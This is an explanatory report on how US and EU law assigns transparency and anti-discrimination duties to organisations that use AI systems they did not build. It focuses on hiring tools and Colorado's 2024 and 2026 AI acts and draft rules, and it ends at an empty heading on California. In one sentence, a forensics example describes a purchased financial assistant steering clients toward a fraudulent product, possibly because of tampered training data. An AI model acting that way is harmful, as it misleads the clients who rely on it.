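# Transparency and anti-discrimination duties for organisations that use AI systems they cannot inspect

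## Who deploys AI systems and what they cannot see

Employers, lenders, landlords, hospitals and insurers use AI systems to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to, whom to accept as a tenant, which patients need extra care and what a policy should cost. Many of them buy these systems. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own decisions or services, whether or not it built the system. The *developer* is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and a *vendor* is a developer or intermediary that supplies it to the deployer. Buying is the norm in hiring, where 90 per cent of US employers screen applicants with AI tools and most rely on the same few vendors, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026).

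American and European laws require deployers to be open about their decisions and forbid them to discriminate. To meet either duty, a deployer may need to know how the AI system works, and often only the vendor knows.

### A chain of four parties

Talenteria sells recruitment software that can score CVs against a job advertisement. According to the company's website, the screening uses models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. An employer buys the software, posts a job and sets a cutoff score. Somebody applies and hears that they were rejected.

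In January and February 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* tested Talenteria's recruitment software by posting ten identical listings for a legal job and submitting the same CV to each. The scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of ten, so a recruiter with a cutoff of 6 would have rejected one copy and interviewed another. When Privacy International did set a cutoff of 6, the software did not put the two lawyers who scored below it in any folder, perhaps because of a technical fault. The tests used free-trial accounts, and Talenteria has since replaced a GPT-4-generation model with GPT-5, so the results may not apply to the current product.

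An employer in this position would have had its own cutoff, the candidate's score and a short written summary of the candidate. The summary did not show how the software turned the text of a CV into a score, and its wording varied between identical candidates. Talenteria told the group that it releases a new version about once a month, sometimes changing the model or the scoring logic. It also wrote that "employers remain responsible for their recruitment process and decisions".

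In a chain like this one, the information divides roughly as follows.

| Information | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data | The model company |
| The prompts and scoring rules that turn the model into a CV ranker, and the history of versions | The software firm |
| Test results | The model company for its model, the software firm for its ranker |
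| Job description, cutoff score, features switched on | The employer |
| Applications, and any answers about race or sex | The employer, often in an account on the software firm's system |
| Who got an interview, who got the job, how they did in it | The employer |
| Applications to other employers, and whatever the CV left out | The applicant |

The software firm is itself a customer and can see little of what its own suppliers do. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a firm that has to explain its predictions but cannot probe the underlying model as it would one of its own. The firm has to base its explanation on those that other companies supply, and errors can accumulate. It can still run tests. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), a study from the hiring vendor Eightfold, compared the company's own hiring model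 with general-purpose models (models that developers can build into many different products) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Each company in the chain can also add standing instructions to a language model but sees only those it wrote, as *Position is Power* (2025) points out, although other companies' instructions may change the result.

Vendors can also lack access to data. In the discrimination suit against Workday, a large HR software company, the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the data belong to the employers, who keep them in accounts that Workday is not free to open.

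The division between vendor and employer also varies with the product. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Each employer helped to make the model by choosing at least 50 of its current staff, and pymetrics trained a classifier to tell their play from that of random people in its database. The employer also decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data. But only pymetrics could follow an applicant from firm to firm, so an employer could not detect patterns across firms from its own applicants. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got a "do not recommend" for all ten, which is more than chance would produce.

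*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses a term from Cobbe and colleagues, the "accountability horizon", for this limited view beyond one's own contractual partners. Trade secrecy is only part of the cause. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only when several companies' components are used together. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) gives a hiring example of such a combined risk, in which a CV parser, a ranking algorithm and an employer's cutoff may each look unbiased alone but discriminate in combination. In that case, no upstream supplier knows about the discrimination, so none can disclose it.

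### Degrees of access

At the lowest level of access, a deployer sees only outputs, such as scores for the people who happened to apply. Documentation adds the developer's account of how it built and tested the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls such information "outside-the-box" access. A deployer that can run tests can also choose the inputs and compare the outputs, for instance by submitting the same CV under two different names. The auditing literature calls this *black-box access*. Full internal access, or white-box access, lets the holder examine the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it.

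An organisation that has a system's outputs cannot necessarily test the system. If an employer has two thousand scored applications and women score lower than men, the scores alone will not show whether the cause is the names, the career breaks or the job titles, since all of these vary together. A tester who can change one detail at a time and run the system again can start to separate these causes. Partly for this reason, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, though outside tests also have limits.

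Definitions of full access differ on whether it includes training data. The same paper notes that white-box access typically excludes this data, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) includes it. The difference matters for discrimination because a hiring system can learn bias from the past decisions it was trained on.

According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the typical company that deploys somebody else's model can see less than the model's provider but more than an outsider. It has logs, prompts and configuration, but no weights or training data. In their example, a financial advice firm buys an assistant that begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs and replay the parts it controls. The model's provider can check whether tampered training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator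 has the harmful outputs and must infer the rest, with less confidence.

Organisations that buy AI systems tend to receive little documentation. Employers, for example, often get high-level summaries instead of detailed system documents, according to Sharma and Molamohammadi. Whether a purchaser can run tests depends on the product and the contract. Privacy International ran tests using trial accounts, so such access is not always hard to get. An ordinary purchase does not include access to the system's internals.

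### What the duties require

Transparency duties take three main forms: notice that an AI system is in use, an explanation of the decision, and records that somebody can check later. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires notice in some cases. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, deployers of certain high-risk systems must tell people that they are subject to the system. High-risk systems are those in uses for which the Act sets its strictest requirements short of a ban.

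Anti-discrimination duties rest on an older distinction between intentional discrimination and disparate impact. *Intentional discrimination* means treating somebody worse because of race, sex, religion or another protected characteristic. An employer that set its software to reject women's CVs would be discriminating intentionally, whoever wrote the software. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The power company had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers.

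A US employment case of this kind now has three steps under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the federal government on law, sets out these steps from the statute in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

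For the first step, US practice relies on the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. A ratio under 0.8 is grounds for scrutiny if the difference is also statistically significant. The result can depend on whether the ratio is calculated across all positions or for each one. Across all of pymetrics's recommendations, Black applicants had a selection rate of 52.5 per cent and white applicants 58.3 per cent, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, as US guidelines do, and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of the 772 positions with enough data. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications were for those positions.

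The third step depends on whether there is a *less discriminatory alternative*, another practice or model that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups. Machine learning has made such alternatives easier to find, at least for whoever trains the model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that developers can often produce many equally accurate models that select different people, some of which have less disparate impact than others. Plaintiffs must show that an alternative exists and would reduce the impact, but how much evidence they need is disputed and the relevance of cost is an open question, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). An employer that bought its ranker can move the cutoff or change vendors, but it cannot train many versions of the model and choose the fairest.

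The US executive branch is also trying to narrow disparate-impact liability. In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel declared unconstitutional the employment guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. The office would confine liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while plaintiffs would need evidence that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. The EEOC has since proposed withdrawing its guidelines and sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

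*DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) notes that the opinion does not change Title VII and that people can still bring their own suits. In an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the office has misdescribed how the standard of proof works. If courts adopted the office's reading, rejected applicants would need proof about causes and alternatives inside a system that even the employer cannot inspect.

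How much a deployer needs to learn from the developer depends on the duty. Telling applicants that software will score them takes no technical knowledge. To keep good records, a deployer needs its own logs and the version of the system in use that day, which it may not know. To explain why a particular applicant scored 5.5, it needs the scoring logic or a reliable substitute. An employer can compute impact ratios from its own outcomes if it knows its applicants' race and sex, but race is missing for about 60 per cent of applicants in the pymetrics data. Proving that a score is related to the job may depend on the vendor's validation work.

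### Why deployers have duties at all

EU lawmakers used the recitals, the explanatory preamble to the AI Act, to explain why they regulate organisations that deploy AI systems even though vendors know much more about the systems. *Recital 93* (ai-act-law.eu) states that risks can come from how an organisation uses a system as well as from its design, and that deployers know more precisely the context of use and the people it is likely to affect. Deployers can therefore spot risks that nobody foresaw during development. *Recital 91* (ai-act-law.eu) adds the need to monitor how a system performs in real life.

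The pymetrics figures partly support this. The vendor's researchers had published only aggregate results, which gave no reason for scrutiny, and the problem appeared in the results for single jobs, the level at which an employer uses the tool. The deployer also chose the system and dealt directly with the rejected person. If buying a tool ended the duty, an employer could avoid its obligations by outsourcing.

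These reasons are persuasive for holding an employer responsible for choosing the tool, setting the cutoff and monitoring local results, but they give little support for making it solely responsible for a scoring rule it has never seen. Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that existing laws create accountability gaps because they assume a control over hiring that employers no longer have. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* takes a middle position, in which the regulated user stays primarily responsible but regulation takes more account of the developers and integrators who shape the risk. The AI Act already moves somewhat in this direction. *Recital 72*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for high-risk systems to be transparent before they reach the market, partly to help deployers fulfil their own obligations.

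### When another company holds the information

A law can thus impose a duty that the deployer cannot perform without information another company holds. There are several ways to respond, and each raises a question to ask about a statute or court ruling.

The law might excuse deployers by requiring only reasonable efforts, or only the information the vendor supplied. That is fair to a small landlord or clinic, but it rewards deployers for not asking vendors for more, and a rejected applicant may have a right that nobody has to honour.

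One approach bars an organisation from making decisions with an AI system if it cannot explain those decisions. This keeps the duty to explain in full force and gives buyers a reason to demand answers. A strict version could also rule out many products now on sale, including some that treat people more evenly than the recruiters they replaced.

If a rule compels the developer to disclose information, it matters which documents the developer must provide, how detailed they must be, and whether the deployer can check them. Compulsion works best when the developer is withholding what it knows. It does much less about a risk that the developer has not noticed, or one that appears only once an employer applies its own cutoff to its own applicants.

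If access to information about an AI system is left to contract, a large bank may be able to insist on test results and advance warning of updates. Most customers have less leverage because the big infrastructure suppliers hardly depend on any one of them. Sharma and Molamohammadi report that contracts rarely require a system to stay as fair after an update as it was before. When the gap between groups of applicants then widens, an employer cannot tell whether its applicants or the algorithm changed.

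## Colorado: from preventing discrimination to explaining decisions

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a general law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. That law, Senate Bill 24-205, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Two years later, before the state had enforced it, the legislature replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which mostly requires deployers to tell people about decisions that went against them. The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

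Both acts cover deployers that bought their systems, and both require developers to provide documents. But preventing discrimination requires knowing how the system treats different groups, while explaining a rejection requires knowing why a particular person scored badly. A vendor may have only one of these kinds of information.

### The 2024 act

Senate Bill 24-205 defined *algorithmic discrimination* as the use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact disfavouring people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Because the definition included impact, it covered unintentional discrimination. The act applied to systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. A *consequential decision* is a decision about whether, and on what terms, someone gets something such as work, credit, housing, insurance,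 health care or education.

Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer that met the act's more specific requirements was presumed to have done so, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption. A later bill to amend the act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning implementing consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, reproduces both provisions. Deployers had a similar duty and presumption.

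To gain the presumption, a deployer had to run a risk-management programme and write an impact assessment for each system, at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, categories of input data, performance metrics and known limitations. It also had to analyse whether using the system created foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination and describe what the deployer had done about them. An employer that had bought a CV ranker could not have written much of this from its own records.

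The act therefore required developers to supply information on how they had evaluated the system for performance and mitigation of algorithmic discrimination before selling it, how they had governed the training data, and how a deployer should monitor the system. If a developer learned that its system had caused discrimination, or probably had, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the deployers it knew of.

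Under this arrangement, an employer would have received much more than the high-level summaries vendors often supply now. But the act did not specify a test or a threshold, so a developer could have complied by honestly describing a weak evaluation.

The 2024 act already required explanations. After an adverse decision about a person, the deployer had to state the principal reason or reasons, meaning the main factors behind that person's result, and how the system had contributed to the decision.

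### Why the legislature replaced it

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with public reservations. He worried about its burden on the industry, and he objected that it regulated the results of using AI systems regardless of intent, which he thought departed from the usual approach of anti-discrimination law. Legislators first postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis also convened a working group to address concerns about the act, and the 2026 replacement adopted several of its recommendations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. In April 2026 xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, challenged the 2024 act in court. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

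According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments, the mandatory risk-management programmes and the detailed disclosures to consumers, which were among the old act's most controversial parts. But the new act covers more organisations. The 2024 act had an exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees, as the compliance site Tech Jack Solutions notes. The new act has no size threshold and also applies to nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. A small landlord therefore has no exemption, though it has fewer duties than a large employer had under the old act.

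### What the 2026 act requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT). ADMT processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The duties apply only if the system "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people or narrowing the field.

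**Documents from the developer (section 1702).** A developer must make five things available to each deployer:

- a general statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses
- a description of the categories of training data, "to the extent known"
- the system's known limitations and risks
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- whatever information the deployer reasonably needs in order to comply with section 1704, which covers notices to consumers

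The developer may protect its trade secrets, but must tell the deployer if it withholds information under the last item. It must also notify the deployer, within a reasonable time, of updates likely to affect the system's outputs or performance. Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer about them. Such notice helps employers whose vendors update their software often. Both the developer and the deployer must keep compliance records for three years.

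Section 1702 does not list the results of bias tests. A developer that tested its ranker and found that it marked down older applicants would probably have to disclose this as a known risk, while a developer that never tested would have no such risk to disclose. A developer that tested and found nothing wrong does not have to share the figures, so its customers could not distinguish it from one that never tested. The fifth item does not cover these results either, because section 1704 is about notices and a deployer can write a notice without knowing the impact ratio.

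The developer's duties cover only systems that were marketed, configured, contracted for or otherwise offered for consequential decisions. An employer that used a general chatbot to rank CVs, against the maker's wishes, would probably have to give applicants notices without receiving any documents to help write them.

**Notices from the deployer (section 1704).** Before using a covered system, the deployer must give clear notice of it, and a prominent public posting or link is sufficient. A fuller disclosure follows within 30 days of an *adverse outcome*, which includes a refusal, a termination and, in some circumstances, materially worse terms. The disclosure has three parts:

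- (a) a plain-language description of the decision and of the role the system played in it
- (b) a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used
- (c) an explanation of the person's rights and how to use them

A lender that must send a federal credit notice about a decision does not have to send a separate Colorado notice if the federal notice also covers what Colorado requires.

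**Correction and human review (section 1705).** After an adverse outcome, a person may ask how to obtain and correct inaccurate personal data used in the decision. This right does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The person may also ask for human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained to review the decision and have the authority to overturn it. They must look at the primary evidence and must not accept the system's output by default.

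The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the principal factors that generated the output. Section 1702 requires instructions for human review, but its general clause about necessary information refers to section 1704 and omits section 1705. A developer could therefore argue that it must explain how to conduct reviews in general but need not supply the factors behind any particular score. This may not matter much in many cases, because a recruiter who reads the CV afresh can reach a new decision without knowing how the software produced the score.

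**Liability for discrimination (section 1707).** The 2026 act imposes no duty to prevent discrimination. It leaves discrimination to existing law, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and confirms that both developers and deployers may be liable under that law. The act divides liability between them according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, marketed, configured or contracted for.

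The act also voids contract terms that protect a developer or deployer from damages for its own part in unlawful discrimination. Suppose a vendor's standard terms oblige customers to cover its losses from discrimination claims. If a court finds the vendor 60 per cent at fault for a ranking tool that penalised women, the vendor cannot use that clause to make the employer pay its share. The parties may still insure themselves. A developer that complied with section 1702 may also keep its indemnity against uses it never intended or offered.

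This is fairer to a small employer than leaving the matter to bargaining power, but it applies only after somebody sues. Dividing fault will also require evidence of what the ranker did and what the employer's cutoff added, and section 1702 does not require the developer to collect it. The parties would have to obtain whatever evidence exists through the ordinary disclosure process in litigation.

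Only the attorney general can enforce the act's own duties. The attorney general must normally first allow 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. This requirement ends in 2030. An applicant who receives a useless notice can complain but cannot sue over it under the act. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time.

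Two large groups of deployers are mostly outside the new duties. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate insurance statute count as complying with the duties in their insurance business. Organisations covered by the federal health privacy law have lighter notice duties, except when they act as employers.

### When the deployer cannot explain

A deployer must provide the details in part (b) of the disclosure only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer". An employer can therefore omit the version number if the vendor never disclosed it. Part (a), which covers the description of the decision and the system's role, has no such limit.

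The attorney general's first draft of the implementing rules, filed on 11 August 2026, is strict about that difference. The draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, requires the disclosure to give the principal reasons for the adverse outcome "with specificity". Under rule 6.4(B)(11), a deployer violates part (a) if it cannot explain how the system materially influenced the decision or used the person's data. Rule 6.4(B)(12) also requires a deployer to be able to explain accurately the principal reasons the system influenced the decision.

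Taken at face value, these two rules would stop an organisation from using a system to make adverse decisions it cannot explain. An employer could not use a vendor's refusal to provide an explanation as an excuse. It would have to obtain one, buy a different product or make the decision without the software. This would give vendors a commercial reason to provide explanations.

It is less clear that the statute supports this. Part (a) mentions the decision and the system's role but not "principal reasons", a phrase in the 2024 act that the legislature did not carry over. An employer always knows its own decision and can say how it used a score, for example that it rejected everyone below 65. On that narrower reading, legislators put no limit in part (a) because a deployer can comply without anything from the vendor.

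The Department can answer that the act tells the attorney general to clarify the content of these disclosures and aims to give consumers "meaningful and understandable information". The role of a score of 58 is hard to understand without some idea of what lowered it. But the narrower reading of part (a) still seems more natural, so a deployer would have a serious argument against rule 6.4(B)(12) if the final rules kept it.

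The August draft also demands more of deployers than of developers. A deployer that cannot explain a decision *does not comply*, while under rule 5.2(C) a developer *should* include instructions, "as appropriate", for working out the primary factors behind a specific output. Section 1702's clause on necessary information gives the deployer a firmer claim on the developer, particularly if the final rules make principal reasons part of the notice, but only the attorney general can enforce that clause. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warned employers that they may need explanations and records of data sources that vendors do not currently provide.

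### A rejected applicant's notice

Suppose a Denver haulage company rejects an applicant for a dispatcher's job in February 2027. The company uses a vendor's software to score applications out of 100 and interviews people who score at least 65. This applicant scored 58. The software also checks licences through a data broker. The company has not used a consumer report that would trigger a separate federal notice. The table shows what the company would have to disclose under the statute and the August draft. The names are invented.

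| Line in the disclosure | Source of the requirement | Who holds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| "We decided not to interview you for the dispatcher's job." | Section 1704(3)(a); August rule 6.4(B)(1) | Employer |
| "Software scored your application. No employee read it before we decided." | Section 1704(3)(a); August rule 6.4(B)(2) | Employer |
| "You scored 58 out of 100. We automatically reject scores below 65." | August rule 6.4(B)(6) and (8) | Employer, which receives the score and sets the cutoff |
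| "The main reason was that you have four months of relevant experience. We require twelve." | August rule 6.4(B)(4) and (12) | Employer for the requirement; vendor, if anyone, for its effect on the score |
| "The software inferred your experience from the job titles and dates on your CV." | August rule 6.4(B)(5) | Employer and applicant for the CV; vendor for the inference |
| "The system was HaulRank, version 4.2, made by Northgate Software." (on request) | Section 1704(3)(b) | Employer for the product; vendor for the exact version |
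| "It used your CV, your application form and licence records from Peak Data." (on request) | Section 1704(3)(b); August rule 6.6(A)(3) | Employer for the CV and form; vendor for the broker; broker for the original source |
| "You can ask us to correct inaccurate data and to have a person reconsider." | Sections 1704(3)(c) and 1705 | Employer |

The employer can write the first three lines and the last one without help. The fourth through seventh depend on the vendor. For the sixth and seventh, the statute excuses gaps in what the vendor supplied, but the August draft contains no such excuse for the fourth and fifth.

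The fourth line helps the applicant most. The contrast between four months and twelve comes from Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment on the rules. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill points out that an applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" does not know what to check. An applicant who learns about the four months can question the record, how the employer applied its requirement, or the inference the software drew. The applicant cannot correct the score of 58 itself, but may be able to correct a factual error behind it, such as a misread date that caused the software to miss two years of work.

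To write the fourth line, the employer must know what lowered the score. Knowing that the job advertisement asked for twelve months' experience is not enough, since the software may have marked the applicant down for something else. If the vendor's ranker adds up points for listed criteria, the vendor can state the reason exactly. A ranker built on a large language model may have produced a number from the whole CV, and the vendor may not know which passages mattered. The employer could copy the written summary that often comes with such a score, but the August draft requires the stated reasons to be accurate, and Privacy International's tests with identical CVs suggest that a fluent summary is weak evidence of the real reason.

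The Department's examples set an easier standard. In the August draft, it accepts a statement that an outcome was "based on the applicant's credit score and length of employment", and a notice to a tenant that a risk score of 82 out of 100 was based on prior rental history and credit score. Neither example gives the weight of any factor or what would have changed the result. If a list of inputs is enough, the haulage company could write that the score of 58 was based on employment history and licence records. Most vendors could supply that information.

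A list of inputs would be easier for deployers to provide, but it may accurately describe what the system used and still omit the reason for the rejection. The problem is worst with a ranker that reads the whole CV, because the complete list might be "your CV". The rule requires principal reasons, but its examples would often let a deployer give less, so how much a vendor has to build will depend on the final wording of both.

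Some applicants could be told even less if the employer's tool draws on a consumer report. In one of the August draft's examples, an employer uses such a tool to pick 10 of 87 applicants and sends the other 77 the notice that federal law requires for these reports. Under August rule 6.7, the employer has to add only the details of the system and its data and the explanation of rights. It would not have to state the principal reasons separately under Colorado's requirement.

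### Documents that pass down the chain

The haulage company's vendor may have built its ranker on somebody else's system. The August draft calls a firm a *midstream developer* if it integrates a covered ADMT into its own covered product and supplies that product to another developer or to a deployer. Rule 4.2 of the draft requires a midstream developer to "reasonably obtain" the upstream developer's documentation and make all of it available downstream. The Department's example is a company that builds an application on third-party large language models and sells it to customers who add their own data.

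The rule helps most when documents exist but have not reached companies further down the chain, and it helps little if the company at the top had no duty to write them. Under the statute, a firm is not the developer of a component if another company built it into a covered system without the firm's actual knowledge. A firm is also not a developer if an unaffiliated company modified the system and so changed its intended use. A maker of general-purpose models may fit one of these exceptions. The August draft seems to allow for this, since its example requires the application company to obtain upstream documents only "to the extent possible".

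Another limit is that each set of documents describes one component. Discrimination that arises only from a combination of components, as in Sharma and Molamohammadi's hiring example, could remain even with full compliance with rule 4.2.

The rules on withholding are stricter than the statute. The statute lets a developer protect trade secrets but requires it to tell the deployer when it withholds information needed for notices. Under August rule 5.3, a developer may withhold such information only if it is a trade secret or legally protected, and must cite the legal authority. If a disclosure would reveal a trade secret, the developer must still satisfy section 1702 without revealing it. A vendor could therefore keep its scoring formula confidential, but it would have to find another way to give the haulage company the information needed for the notice.

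A deployer may also withhold trade secrets from consumers if it tells them it is doing so. This exception is hard to apply when the vendor is the one refusing to disclose. The haulage company cannot withhold a reason it has never received, and under August rule 6.4(B)(12) its lack of an explanation is itself the violation. The company also cannot easily judge whether the vendor's claim of secrecy is genuine, though the requirement to cite legal authority at least gives the attorney general something to examine.

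The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the Department asked in its hearing notice how to allocate duties when a vendor operates the tool for the deployer. This arrangement is common in hiring. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) also noted that the question was open.

### The October draft and the replies

The Department published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 that changed both the content and the numbering of the rules. The rule on answering requests for information about a system moved from 6.6 in August to 7.6 in October, and consumer rights moved from rule 7 to rule 8. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) gives the clearest account of the contested provisions, setting out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation.

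Both drafts require a deployer to name its sources of personal data, such as a particular data broker, court, school or former employer. The August draft also required the deployer to name the original source when a broker had obtained the data from somebody else. October rules 7.6(A)(5)–(6) go further and presume that the deployer knows the source of any information a vendor uses on its behalf, and the sources upstream of a data broker. The haulage company would be presumed to know where Peak Data got its licence records.

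Crenshaw replies that naming every source is infeasible for deployers with complex vendor relationships and could expose them to fraud, security problems and the loss of trade secrets. The Chamber would require deployers to name only categories, such as "public records" or "application data". Failing that, it wants the presumption removed and the duty limited to naming whoever supplied information directly to the deployer. It also argues that requiring every source would make the statute's separate mention of categories unnecessary.

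The last argument is weak, because an applicant may want to know both that the employer used licence records and where they came from. The Chamber's better argument rests on the limit in section 1704(3)(b), which covers sources of data as well as version numbers. If a deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that it asked and the vendor did not answer, the presumption is compatible with that limit. Otherwise, the rule would remove an excuse that the legislature gave. The presumption is a sensible way to stop employers from staying deliberately ignorant of the vendor's own sources, since an employer can ask for a list before signing. It makes less sense for sources two or three companies further up the supply chain, where the employer has no contracts.

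The October draft also determines which systems the act covers in practice. The Department had offered two standards for "materially influence" and chose the second, which Byte Back judged would make it easier for businesses to escape the act. According to Crenshaw, October rule 6.1(A) presumes material influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. A deployer can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information or that the organisation consistently applied a hard cutoff.

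The Chamber objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a good recruiter and a good ranker will often agree, and the recruiter's independent judgement would then trigger the presumption. That is true, but it is reasonable to ask the employer for the evidence, since it knows what its recruiter read and can keep a record of it, while the applicant cannot find out. The rebuttal also matters to a deployer that cannot explain its system. If a recruiter reads each application properly before deciding, the company may owe no explanation of the score, because the score did not materially influence the decision. Some employers may, however, document a careful review that nobody carried out.

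The Chamber also objects to October rule 8.3(B)(2), which treats a person's final score or ranking as personal data that a deployer must produce on request. It fears that people could use scores to reverse-engineer the model, and wants deployers to disclose only the categories of data behind the scores. That change would remove one of the few exact facts in the disclosure, since an applicant who knows the score can at least compare it with the cutoff. October rules 8.3(C) and 8.4(C) give a deployer that does not hold the relevant data fifteen days to list every third party that does, and the Chamber asks for forty-five.

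Consumer groups think the rules are too lenient. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, asked for rules that would close loopholes in the statute (EPIC, 2026). In October they welcomed the proposed rules as a step forward but identified provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified at the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The groups' concern applies most to provisions that let deployers avoid duties under the act, such as the test for material influence and the "commercially reasonable" limit on human review. The Chamber is concerned about what happens to deployers that remain subject to those duties.

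Thornhill, also commenting on the October draft, asks for reasons specific to the decision and for a distinction between the factors behind a score and the institution's reasons for acting on it. The haulage company could fully explain its cutoff without explaining why the applicant scored 58.

### Where the rules and the lawsuit stand

The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027. Comments closed with the hearing on 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Final rules do not appear to have been published by 20 November, when Zweifel-Keegan compared Colorado's act with California's finished regulations. It is therefore unclear whether the strict August provisions on deployers that cannot explain their decisions, or the October presumption about data sources, will become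 law. Even if the final rules drop them, the statutory duty to describe the decision and the system's role will still apply.

Businesses will have little time to adapt. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that, on the day of the hearing, groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about the short compliance period and possible conflicts with existing laws. The Chamber had asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The Department kept the January date, but promised in its cover letter to the October draft to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. Crenshaw notes that such a statement does not bind later decisions. A deployer that asked its vendor for reasons and got none would probably not be an early target, but it would have no guarantee.

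Separately, enforcement was suspended after xAI sued over the 2024 act. After the legislature had passed the replacement, Tech Jack Solutions described the case, *xAI v. Weiser*, as still technically active, with the attorney general's pause on enforcement in place. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in early October that enforcement was still suspended.

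The pause spared deployers from duties that, on paper, seem to have applied during the second half of 2026. The duties in the 2024 act were due to start on 30 June 2026, and Senate Bill 26-189 does not repeal them until 1 January 2027. The repeal will remove most of what xAI challenged, so the company would presumably need to amend its claims to attack the new act. Because the pause was agreed for the old act, it is a poor reason for deployers to ignore the January deadline.

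### California's different bargain

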